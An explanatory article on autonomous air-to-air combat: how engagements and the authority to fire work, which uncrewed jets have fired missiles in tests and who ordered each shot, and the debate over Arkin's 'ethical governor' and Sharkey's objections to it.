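# Autonomous air-to-air combat and human judgement in the decision to fire

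## How an air-to-air engagement works and where the decision to fire falls

Air-to-air combat is fighting between aircraft in flight. For most of its history, the aircraft that fired had a pilot aboard, and either that pilot or a commander on the radio decided whether to fire. Autonomous air-to-air combat gives part of this work to software. Uncrewed fighters have already flown interceptions and launched air-to-air missiles, usually with a person still giving the order to fire. People disagree about how that order changes when there is no one aboard who could die or balk at killing.

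An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting an aircraft to firing on it and judging the result. In a crewed force, several people make decisions that contribute to firing, some of them before anyone takes off, although "the decision to fire" sounds like a single moment.

### From first contact to the result

A fight today would probably begin beyond visual range, where the pilot knows the other aircraft only through sensors and reports. In the training manual *Air Combat Maneuvering*, US Navy instructors treat this as the most likely way to meet a real enemy. *Poker* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the odds of a missile kill, puts the typical distance at tens of kilometres. The example used here is a pair of American fighters defending an airfield, because the United States publishes much of its procedure.

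An engagement starts when a radar detects something. The radar may be a fighter's own or one that feeds a controller, the person on the ground or in a command aircraft who directs the interception. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), published by the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes common manuals for the US armed services, gives radio priority to whoever has the best view of the situation. Early on, that is the controller. Successive radar returns make up a track. Before anyone decides whether to use force, the controller sorts the contacts into groups and reports each group's position, altitude and heading. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), which lists the code words crews use to keep messages short, defines a group as any number of aircraft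 within three nautical miles of one another.

The next step is to identify the unknown aircraft as friendly, hostile or neither. Until then, it is called a BOGEY. A pilot can ask the controller to DECLARE a group, and the controller may answer FRIENDLY, NEUTRAL, BANDIT, HOSTILE or UNABLE. BANDIT means a positively identified enemy, but under ALSSA's definition it does not imply "direction or authority to engage".

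Positive identification is the degree of certainty about a target that the rules require before anyone fires. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) the phrase stands for the evidence and not the threshold: an identification that rests on physical characteristics of the target, such as its appearance, its emissions or its reply to a coded electronic query. Where crews cannot get that, a commander may accept weaker evidence if the rules support it, at a higher risk of hitting a friend. (According to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, a new edition of the joint doctrine followed in April 2023. It changed "attaining" to "achieving" in the definition of combat identification, the process of characterising a target well enough to decide on an attack.)

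The same doctrine divides permission into three authorities, and holding one does not mean holding another. Identification authority is the power to assign the label, commit authority is the power to send a fighter to intercept, and engagement authority is the power to order the attack. Planners decide in advance what should trigger a commit, such as a distance from the defended airfield or a particular type of enemy aircraft. Commanders decide who may order it. If only the controller has that authority, the mission commander can only recommend a commit. If only the flight leader has it, the controller makes the recommendation.

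Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation across the services. The commander normally delegates it to the officer in charge of air defence, who may delegate it further. A commander can also delegate the power to commit but keep the power to engage, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff say is done "to prevent inadvertent escalation by a lower-level command." Some of the delay in a crewed force is therefore deliberate rather than a result of human hesitation.

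Once a fighter crew has the authority to fire, it may do so if it determines that a group is hostile and that the rules of engagement are met. By default, someone calls out when the nearest fighter and the nearest group are 60 nautical miles (about 110 kilometres) apart. As targeting begins, radio priority moves from the controller to the fighters. A pilot who calls TARGETED takes responsibility for a group. The controller stays silent if their own information agrees, and speaks up if the pilot has the wrong group or has miscounted its aircraft. Much of the remaining work is mental. Armstrong Laboratory (1993), a US Air Force research centre, analysed a defensive mission in the F-15C fighter to identify the critical tactical decisions and the information a pilot has to process to make them.

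Deciding when to fire involves calculating the weapons engagement zone, the region of space in which a weapon can hit its target. (Air defence planners use almost the same term for a block of airspace that one weapon system is responsible for defending.) Dantas and colleagues define the maximum range as the farthest at which a missile can effectively reach an aircraft that does nothing to avoid it. Closer in is the somewhat misnamed no-escape zone, where the missile should hit unless the target takes specific defensive action. Below the minimum range, the missile's fuze cannot arm. These limits change with the position and orientation of both aircraft. An onboard computer keeps recalculating them, usually by interpolating in a table of simulated missile flights, and can display the result to the pilot.

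Dantas and colleagues argue that a pilot who knows the zone's limits still knows little about the space between them. A target that turns away may outrun a missile fired from maximum range. A shot from deeper inside the zone is more likely to hit, but the pilot has to fly closer to an opponent who has a zone too. They trained a model on simulated launches to estimate the probability of a kill, accounting for the target's possible turns and its delay in making them. A better estimate helps, but the pilot still has to wait between the first possible shot and a good one, and nerve would matter most during that wait.

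Then the pilot fires and calls FOX THREE, the code for a missile that carries its own radar. The aircraft may send the missile updates on the target's position in mid-flight. At a certain range, the missile's seeker switches on and tracks the target by itself. The missile steers by proportional navigation, turning in proportion to how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating, so that it heads for the point where the two paths will meet. A CEASE FIRE order does not stop it, since under ALSSA's definition missiles in flight "will continue to intercept". A different emergency order, HOLD FIRE, requires crews to destroy missiles in flight, which they can do only if they can still command them.

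Even in ordinary crewed fighters, the last stretch of a radar-guided missile's flight is already automatic. The missile homes in on its target without any further check on whose aircraft it is. A pilot who decides to fire may be unable to stop the missile afterwards.

After the shot, someone has to judge the result, again mostly from sensors. Under a shoot-look-shoot doctrine, the shooter assesses one missile's effect before launching another. In a DOUBLE TAP, the shooter fires two missiles at the same aircraft without waiting to assess the first. The code word FADED means that a group has disappeared from the sensors, either because it was destroyed or because it dived out of coverage. The crew then shoots again, closes in or returns to base.

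In a close-range gun fight, one pilot does all of this. Controllers treat a fighter as merged once it is within three to five nautical miles of a group. From then on, the engaged pilot has first priority on the radio and the controller has last. The pilot can see the other aircraft, and *Air Combat Maneuvering* says that even the most inept pilot will eventually kill an opponent who has lost sight of them. Lee, Breau and Erhardt write in Aerospace America that the fight depends on angles, acceleration, tight turning circles and split-second choices. Cannon shells do not home, so the pilot aims every burst and can stop firing at any time.

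A long-range fight can still become a close-range one if the enemy survives the missiles, the crew notices the enemy late, or the crew has to identify the other aircraft by eye before shooting it down. The Navy manual treats this last case as very likely. Software has already beaten an experienced pilot in simulated gun fights, but that result concerns flying and aiming far more than the decision whether to shoot.

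### When the rules allow a shot

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, against whom and on whose authority a force may use its weapons. They mix law with policy and can be stricter than the law. For example, an air force may forbid its pilots to fire beyond visual range or across a border. According to the Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, one purpose of the rules is to avoid provoking a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response.

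The Operational Law Handbook defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people and property they have orders to protect. It defines hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force, where "imminent" does not have to mean immediate. A missile launch is a hostile act. A fighter that turns towards a patrol and locks its radar on may be showing hostile intent, or its pilot may only be posturing. Crews may fire in self-defence in response to either a hostile act or hostile intent. They should try to de-escalate first if time and circumstances allow, though the rules do not oblige them to.

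People infer intent from behaviour, and they sometimes get it wrong. Gaston (2017) describes civilians in Afghanistan who died because they came too close to a checkpoint or convoy, ran away when foreign troops approached, or were tending irrigation ditches. These cases come from a ground war, but a pilot with a radar track and a voice on the radio has, if anything, less evidence of intent than a soldier at a checkpoint.

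Commanders can remove the need to judge intent. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act or threat, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. The basis for shooting, in the handbook's phrase, "shifts from conduct to status". A machine would then have much less to do, because deciding whether an aircraft belongs to the enemy is a classification problem that sensors can directly help with, while deciding whether a pilot is about to shoot means inferring that person's plans, usually during a political crisis. Commanders can also shift the burden of proof by setting up a weapons free zone to protect key sites, where crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

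### What a force can hand to a machine

Flying the aircraft, choosing the target and weapon release (the act of firing) are separate tasks, though talk of autonomous fighters tends to blur them together. A force can automate any of them without the others. The US Army's Gray Eagle drone takes off and lands automatically, which raises no question about killing. Some air defence systems, including the Patriot missile battery, can identify what they detect without human involvement, at an acknowledged risk of firing on friendly forces or civilians. An aircraft could also fly itself and choose a target, then wait for a person to approve firing the missile.

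Lee and colleagues, in Aerospace America, expect that arrangement for armed collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fight under the direction of a crewed aircraft or a controller. They also mention plans under which such jets might fight without a human in the loop. In the usual terms, a human in the loop must approve each shot, a human on the loop watches and can stop a shot, and a human out of the loop can do neither. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition includes an aircraft whose supervisor can veto a shot, because the aircraft can fire without any action by the supervisor.

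If the data link breaks, an aircraft that needs a supervisor's approval to fire does not shoot, but one that is only subject to a veto can still fire unless its designers have programmed it not to, because the supervisor can no longer stop it. Lee and colleagues rule out remote piloting for air combat because even a brief break in the link could lose the mission.

Engineers can write some of an aircraft's behaviour as fixed instructions. For the rest they can use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a simulated fight, the program receives data on the situation, picks an action (turn, climb, fire) and receives a reward set by a rule called the reward function. Hitting the enemy might earn plus one and losing the aircraft minus one. Over many fights, the training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Formally,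 the goal is to find the behaviour with the highest average value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count a little less. Lee and colleagues think such training can cover manoeuvre, target selection and weapon employment, but they warn that a simulator will very likely fall short of real air combat. The training also won't teach the program to spare airliners if the reward function doesn't account for them.

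### Where hesitation comes from

Hesitation is delay or refusal to fire. A pilot who fears for their own safety may break off early or never close to a good range. A pilot who has the shot may be reluctant to kill, or may have doubts about the target. These causes look the same from outside because in each case the missile stays on the aircraft. The distinction matters because each cause applies differently to a machine.

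A program flying a jet has no life to lose, so it has no fear for itself, and it has no aversion to killing. Engineers can imitate fear by attaching a penalty to the loss of the aircraft, but how cautiously the program then flies depends heavily on the size of the penalty they choose.

Doubt does not have to be a feeling. A program can carry an estimate, p, of the probability that a target is hostile, and its designers can forbid it to fire below some threshold. Suppose that a correct shot is worth B. Suppose that a wrongful shoot-down, the destruction of a friendly, civilian or otherwise unlawful target, costs C. And suppose that holding fire against an aircraft that does turn out to be hostile costs L. Firing beats waiting on average when

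pB − (1 − p)C > −pL, that is, when p > C / (B + C + L).

If B is 1, C is 99 and L is 0, the shooter should be more than 99% sure before firing. If L is instead 100, because the pilot expects to die if the other side shoots first, the threshold drops to just under 50%. These numbers are invented, and no air force writes its rules this way. But the calculation shows that fear for their own life can make a pilot shoot sooner as well as later. Taking the pilot out of the jet removes only part of L, since the jet may be protecting a crewed aircraft or a city.

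A machine could also respond to doubt as crews do, by asking the controller to declare the group or by flying closer to look. All of this requires p to be accurate, which depends on sensors and data. If p is badly wrong, the result may be a wrongful shoot-down and perhaps a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

People who accept this still disagree about who should decide to fire. Some argue that a machine, with no life to protect, can hold its fire where a frightened pilot would shoot. Others want a person to decide on every shot, because they do not believe any threshold can replace human judgement about killing. Still others answer that people can exercise that judgement in advance, by setting rules and limits before the aircraft takes off.

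## What uncrewed fighters have done and who ordered them to fire

The argument over who should decide to fire is still mostly about the future. By early December 2026, four types of uncrewed jet had fired air-to-air missiles in tests. A person gave the order to fire in every case where the organisers have disclosed who did. Software has taken over much more of the flying. It has fought practice dogfights against human pilots, manoeuvred jets for long-range shots and carried out broad orders from a pilot in another aircraft.

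### Software against human pilots

After a program beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved the work to a real jet. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In 2023 it fought crewed F-16s over Edwards Air Force Base in California (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

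Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the program off, but none had to during the dogfights. The announcement gives no score and does not list the training rules that applied. It also describes no weapon release, real or simulated, and so no order to fire. The flights are good evidence that a trained program can fly safely very close to another fighter. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that focusing on the dogfighting misses the point, which was to start testing this kind of software in the air. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the jet. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that it flew at more than 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed aircraft.

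In 2023, Chinese military researchers reported a dogfight between much smaller aircraft. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* describes two fixed-wing drones, one flown by a program and the other by a person on the ground. The person dived, hoping that the program would follow and crash. Instead, the program moved into an ambush position, waited for the other drone to pull up, and won the dogfight in about 90 seconds.

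The Chinese team listed having no fear of harm among a machine's advantages. Their test can't support that, because the human was on the ground and also had nothing to fear. Faster reactions and better prediction, which the team also claimed, are more likely explanations for the result. The human may also have had a worse view of the fight than a pilot in a cockpit would.

Dogfights involve little of the waiting that makes long-range combat stressful. In 2025, Saab, the Swedish manufacturer of the Gripen fighter, and the German software company Helsing tested a program called Centaur at long range. On the first flight (28 May), the pilot of a Gripen E handed control to Centaur, which flew the jet through a beyond-visual-range scenario and cued the pilot to engage. On the third flight (3 June), the opponent was a real Gripen D. Airforce Technology's *Saab, Helsing reach milestone with AI integration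 in Gripen E* reports that the testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and also tried the program with its command-and-control data disabled.

In these flights, the software determined when a shot was worth taking and cued the pilot, who decided whether to fire. This kept a human in the loop, although a pilot who has learned that the cues are usually right may follow them with little deliberation. Saab has since flown a program of its own in similar scenarios. According to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, the company thinks such programs could assist a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside a crewed one.

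American testers have also moved towards longer ranges. In April 2026 they gave the X-62A an infrared pod that detects and tracks other aircraft by their heat. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that software flew 27 intercepts against a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights. The software used the pod's data to guide the aircraft towards its target in real time. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) also describes the jet guiding itself into intercept positions. Finding a target and reaching a position to attack it are most of an engagement, but neither account mentions a shot.

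In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that a program had flown an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, unlike the X-62A, which is one of a kind. DARPA called this "human-on-the-loop" testing, while Smith (2026), in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*, called it "human-in-the-loop". Both meant that a test pilot in the cockpit can take back the controls with a switch. Taylor (2025), in *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing*, reported that Anduril, which makes the uncrewed YFQ-44A, also put an operator "on the loop" for that aircraft's first flights in 2025. None of these phrases specifies who would approve a missile launch, because a jet can have a human on the loop for flying and a human in the loop for firing.

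### Four missile shots

Remotely piloted drones had fired missiles before these tests (New Atlas, *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*), but a person on the ground operated their flight controls. In the newer tests, software flies the aircraft.

Turkey's Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet made by Baykar, was the first to fire. *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) dates the shot to 29 November 2025. The target was a real jet-powered drone off the Black Sea coast. Baykar said the Kizilelma's own radar detected and tracked the target and a Turkish-made Gokdogan missile hit it, according to TRT World's *Turkish KIZILELMA becomes first UAV to fire air-to-air missile at jet-powered target*. TRT World's *Türkiye's Kizilelma rules skies* reports that in an earlier test the aircraft locked its radar onto a crewed F-16 from 48.2 kilometres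 away and simulated a launch.

The Turkish account does not identify who authorised the shot. Five F-16s were flying with the Kizilelma, and *Not today, but soon* (2026), an Australian commentary in The Strategist, argues that someone aboard one of them most likely gave permission, since Baykar and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first attempt. This is a sensible guess. The uncertainty matters more here than it would elsewhere because the Kizilelma carried everything the shot required, including the radar that supplied the target data, so a person's approval may have been the only outside input.

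Australia's test, on 8 December 2025, divided the same work among three aircraft. The shooter was an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force. A crewed F/A-18F fighter flew alongside it, and an E-7A, a radar aircraft that directs others, supervised. ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* carries Boeing's account of what followed:

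1. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the Ghost Bat once it was in the air.
2. The F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data.
3. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position for the shot.
4. The E-7A authorised the attack, and the Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided missile.

The missile destroyed a real target, which Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025) identifies as an Australian-made Phoenix jet drone. In the terms of American air defence doctrine, crewed aircraft identified the target and authorised the engagement, while the Ghost Bat carried and fired the missile. The Strategist suggests that the Ghost Bat may have relied on the fighter's data because it had no radar.

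The American shots came later and had no physical targets. The US Air Force announced on 15 July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", one that exists only as data. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told reporters that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give more detail, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). Anduril said that its software, Lattice, "ingested a target track", an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed.

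New Atlas credits the software with more than Anduril does, writing that Lattice sought out the target, locked on and computed an intercept course before a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire. Anduril describes ingesting a track, which means taking in data about a target, and that data may have come from a source outside the aircraft. Anduril's version is safer to rely on, since the company would have had every reason to advertise a search by the aircraft itself. In both accounts, a person ordered the shot.

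On 30 November 2026 the Air Force announced a similar shot by its other new uncrewed fighter, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics. The aircraft fired an AIM-120 at a digital target. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* that it was the first of its kind to fire from an internal weapons bay. Carrying missiles inside helps keep the aircraft's radar signature small. According to the Air Force release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), earlier flights with inert missiles had checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. The published accounts of the shot do not identify the operator or describe the order to fire, though the programme's rule on weapon release would have required one.

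### One pilot, several aircraft

In each missile test, one uncrewed aircraft fired one missile while many people watched. The US Air Force plans to use these jets in groups, directed by pilots who are also flying their own aircraft.

It took a step towards that in October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot acted as a "quarterback", sending high-level orders which the YFQ-44A's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force has not disclosed what those tasks were. The public therefore doesn't know whether the pilot ordered the aircraft to fire a simulated missile, or gave a broader order and left the timing to the software. An order to defend an area of sky, for example, leaves the software many more choices than an order to shoot a particular aircraft.

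Later that month, on 26 October, several collaborative combat aircraft using Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and practised beyond-visual-range tactics against other aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or which models they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Neither report mentions a weapon launch or who would have approved one.

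The US Navy had tried a mixture of real and simulated aircraft the previous December. *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* (Taylor, 2026) describes the test, in which Hivemind flew two real target drones, linked to a virtual F/A-18 and two simulated adversaries. This is a cheap way to rehearse group tactics, but it does not test whether sensors can distinguish among many real aircraft.

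Shield AI also expects that the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would fix faults quickly, but a pilot who learned on Monday how the aircraft behaves may be directing a somewhat different program on Tuesday. The change could weaken the pilot's sense of what an order will lead to, which is a large part of what makes the order meaningful.

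Both American aircraft received the go-ahead for production in June 2026. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually a fleet of 1,000. For fiscal year 2027 it has requested $996.5 million to buy them, another $150 million for advance purchases and about $1.37 billion for research and development. Breaking Defense reports that each costs about a third as much as an F-35A, which would be roughly $28 million. Both types are due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that they will operate there alongside the Air Force's existing aircraft.

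An operator can easily approve every shot when there is one aircraft, one missile and one known target. Approving every shot will be harder for a pilot who is directing several uncrewed jets while under attack.

### "Autonomous" in the headlines and in the rule

Many headlines suggest that humans no longer make the decision to fire. SlashGear's *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* is about a single missile fired by the YFQ-42A, and the article mentions the digital target and the operator commands. Boeing advertised the Ghost Bat's shot as an "autonomous weapon engagement" in the same release that describes its authorisation from an E-7A. The Strategist put "fully autonomous air combat is coming" in its headline, but its article says a human probably approved both of the shots it discusses. In most of these cases, "autonomous" fairly describes the flying, but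 readers could easily think it describes the decision to kill.

The US Air Force uses "autonomously" in two ways in its July announcement of the YFQ-44A shot. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states the rule that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" (CCA stands for collaborative combat aircraft). The decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. A paragraph later, General Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes for the Pentagon, says the tests confirm that the aircraft "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

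The two statements can both be true if the rule concerns who decides to fire and White is talking about who carries out the steps. New Atlas reports that in the July shot, the supervisor gave the order to fire and the onboard computer then handled the release. If that is all White means, the aircraft resembles an existing fighter, whose pilot also leaves much of the launch and guidance to computers.

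But his phrase would also cover a much looser arrangement. If a pilot defines the parameters as one radar track and a time limit of thirty seconds, the pilot has approved a particular shot. The pilot could instead define them as a block of airspace, a type of enemy aircraft and a period of twenty minutes, and let the uncrewed jet fire at anything that fits. A person would still have made a decision, and made it exclusively, but the aircraft would then be an autonomous weapon system.

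The Air Force probably does not intend the looser version at present. In the one American shot for which a detailed account exists, an operator tasked the aircraft against a specific target. But the published rule does not specify whether one decision can cover several missiles, how long an approval lasts, or what the operator must know about the target before approving a shot. The rule is also one programme's stated principle, separate from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the Air Force could revise it without building a different aircraft.

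The rule is hardest to apply when the data link is broken. An operator cannot keep command and control "at all times" if the enemy is jamming the radio, and the statement does not cover what the aircraft should do then. An aircraft that needed fresh approval could not fire its missiles during the jamming, but one allowed to fire within parameters a pilot had set beforehand still could. Commanders who were losing a fight would have a strong reason to prefer preset parameters, even if nobody had planned to use the aircraft that way.

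Other countries may not adopt the American rule. Baykar has said that Kizilelmas will eventually patrol and intercept on their own in designated airspace. The Strategist raises the question of whether that means zones where anything in the air is an allowable target. It also reports that US officials, including Kendall, have acknowledged that fully autonomous opponents would make it harder for the West to maintain human supervision.

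### What has not happened in public

As far as public reporting up to early December 2026 shows, no uncrewed fighter has chosen a crewed aircraft as its target and shot it down in war, though secret programmes or unreported combat could make that wrong. No published account describes an uncrewed fighter firing an air-to-air missile without a person's permission either, although the Turkish shot leaves some doubt.

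The tests also left out most of what makes the decision to fire difficult. Each missile went towards a drone or digital target that the organisers had set up. Nobody had to work out whether an unknown aircraft was a bomber or an airliner, and no one has reported a target that fired back. Software has flown against crewed jets only in exercises, with safety pilots or test pilots on hand. A pilot was still in the Gripen when Saab and Helsing disabled Centaur's command-and-control data.

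The accounts also do not describe an uncrewed fighter that had permission to shoot but held its fire because the evidence had changed, or an operator who looked at the track and refused to let it fire. Testing this would be fairly simple. The organisers could add a simulated airliner to the digital targets without warning the operator, then record what the software recommended and what the operator did.

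## The case that a machine without fear can hold its fire

One argument for letting machines fire without a person's approval is that they could be more restrained than people. Its best-known advocate is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) proposes a design for armed robots that obey the laws of war, and *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) gives the moral argument in a shorter form. Arkin doesn't expect such machines to behave perfectly, but he thinks they could behave better than human soldiers, who in his view often behave badly.

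### The argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in combat sometimes attack the wrong target because they are afraid, angry or too sure of what they are seeing.
2. A machine has no life to protect, and engineers need not build in anything like anger.
3. When a target's identity is in doubt, a machine can therefore wait or move closer where a person would feel compelled to shoot.
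4. Engineers can write the laws of war and the rules of engagement into its software, and its sensors will eventually be good enough to apply them.
5. So such machines could kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. If they can, commanders may have a moral duty to use them.

Arkin's evidence about people comes mostly from ground wars. He cites a 2006 survey in which the US Army Surgeon General's office questioned soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so, and violations were also more common among those who had lost a member of their team. This is decent evidence about anger and revenge among infantry, but weaker evidence about fighter pilots, who rarely meet civilians and may know their target only as a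 radar track.

Arkin's example from air defence is the USS Vincennes, the American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Fear may have made this worse, but the two are different failings. A machine could make a similar mistake if its designers set its starting estimate of the probability that an unknown aircraft is hostile too high.

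### What this would mean in an interception

If an unknown aircraft turns towards a patrolling fighter and locks onto it with radar, a pilot might reasonably see hostile intent and fire in self-defence. An uncrewed jet could instead keep its sensors on the other aircraft, ask the controller for help, or fly close enough to identify it by camera. If the other aircraft then fires, there is little doubt left about its intent. The air force may lose the jet, but no pilot dies. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. He points out that armies already teach soldiers to accept risk for the sake of civilians, and that some soldiers find this hard.

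Removing the pilot could greatly raise the certainty needed before firing, which rises as L, the harm from holding fire against a real enemy, falls. With the same invented numbers as before, a pilot who expected to die by waiting, and so put L at 100, needed to be just under 50% certain. If losing an empty jet counts as only 5, the certainty needed rises to about 94%.

The argument is weaker when waiting puts other people at risk. If the unknown aircraft may be a bomber heading for the airfield, L is large even with nobody in the jet. Arkin's reasoning works best for patrols in a tense period before a war, when the jet itself is the most likely target.

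Even then, the pilot on the other side can still be afraid of being killed, because an uncrewed jet that closes in to identify a fighter can look like one that is closing in to attack. An attack on an uncrewed jet would also plausibly still count as a hostile act against US forces, so the ordinary rules would probably permit it to shoot back. Commanders would have to order it to show more restraint than those rules require.

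### A pilot on the ground is also safe

The US government has made a related argument in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Its *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) holds that robotic systems reduce the need for immediate fire in self-defence because they expose fewer people to attack, and that troops who are farther from the enemy can show "tactical patience". A later statement, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), again lists this among the ways such technology could reduce risks to civilians.

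The examples in the 2018 paper include remotely piloted aircraft and ground robots that scout ahead of a patrol. These machines keep people out of danger while still letting them decide whether to shoot. An operator in a ground station has no reason to fear a missile fired at the aircraft. So if fear for one's own life were the whole problem, an uncrewed aircraft with a human in the loop would solve it.

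Arkin answers that remote operators can still be angry or misread a situation, and he cites reports of abuses involving Predator and Reaper drones even with a human operator directly in charge. He also worries that distance makes killing feel unreal. These points are reasonable, but they concern anger, error and detachment rather than fear. The absence of fear is the most intuitive part of his case, and it supports removing the pilot from the aircraft much more than removing a person from the decision to fire.

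### The ethical governor

Arkin also tried to show how a machine might hold its fire. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. One result was the "ethical governor", a piece of software that checks every proposed attack. It takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. It works in this order:

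1. The ordinary control software proposes an attack. The governor sits between that software and the weapons.
2. The governor receives the sensors' classification of the target and a number for how certain it is. People set the minimum certainty before the mission.
3. It turns the data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a hospital".
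4. It retrieves the rules. The laws of war sit in a long-term store, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the mission sit in a short-term one.
5. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
6. It checks for an obligation, meaning a rule or order that requires the attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
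7. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that would hit the target with the least harm to civilians and property. The limit on acceptable harm rises with the target's military importance. If every combination exceeds the limit, it blocks the attack.
8. If the attack passes, the weapon can fire. If not, the governor reports which rule stood in the way.

In symbols, an attack goes ahead only if

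λ ≥ τ, F = 0, O ≥ 1 and D ≤ D_max.

Here λ is the certainty about the target and τ is the minimum certainty required. F is the number of prohibitions the attack would break, O is the number of obligations that require it, D is the expected harm and D_max is the limit on that harm.

This design holds fire by default because it needs an instruction to shoot. If its confidence in the target's identity (λ) falls short of the threshold for firing (τ), the aircraft could manoeuvre to get a better look. Arkin thinks fear discourages people from doing this.

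Arkin's team tried a prototype of the governor on a simulated drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one case, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside an area where the drone had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings, although people in the taxi might still have died.

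The simulation gave the governor correct information about what each target was, and the weapon effects and harm limits were hypothetical. The tests are therefore evidence that the logic can work when its inputs are right, but they do not show whether real sensors could supply those inputs.

Engineers could easily add some rules for a fighter, such as prohibiting shots across a border or requiring an order against a force that commanders have declared hostile. A rule about hostile intent would be much harder to write, because someone would have to specify which turns, speeds and radar signals show that a pilot is about to shoot. The governor would apply that definition even to a pilot who was only posturing.

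### Whether software can make the legal judgements

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thinks Arkin left out the difficult part. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" because it depends on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He argues that robots lack three things they would need to tell soldiers from civilians:

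- Their sensors may detect a person without revealing much else about them.
- The law gives no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. One of the main treaties defines a civilian simply as someone who is not a combatant.
- They lack the common sense to understand what is happening around a target.

Sharkey's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radar signals and dives onto any radar not in its database of friendly ones. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school.

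His point about sensors has weakened the most, because image recognition has improved greatly since 2012. Air combat also avoids some of the hardest cases, such as recognising a wounded soldier. But a better camera does not help much when the target is tens of kilometres away, and a program that identifies an aircraft's type may still have no information about why it is there.

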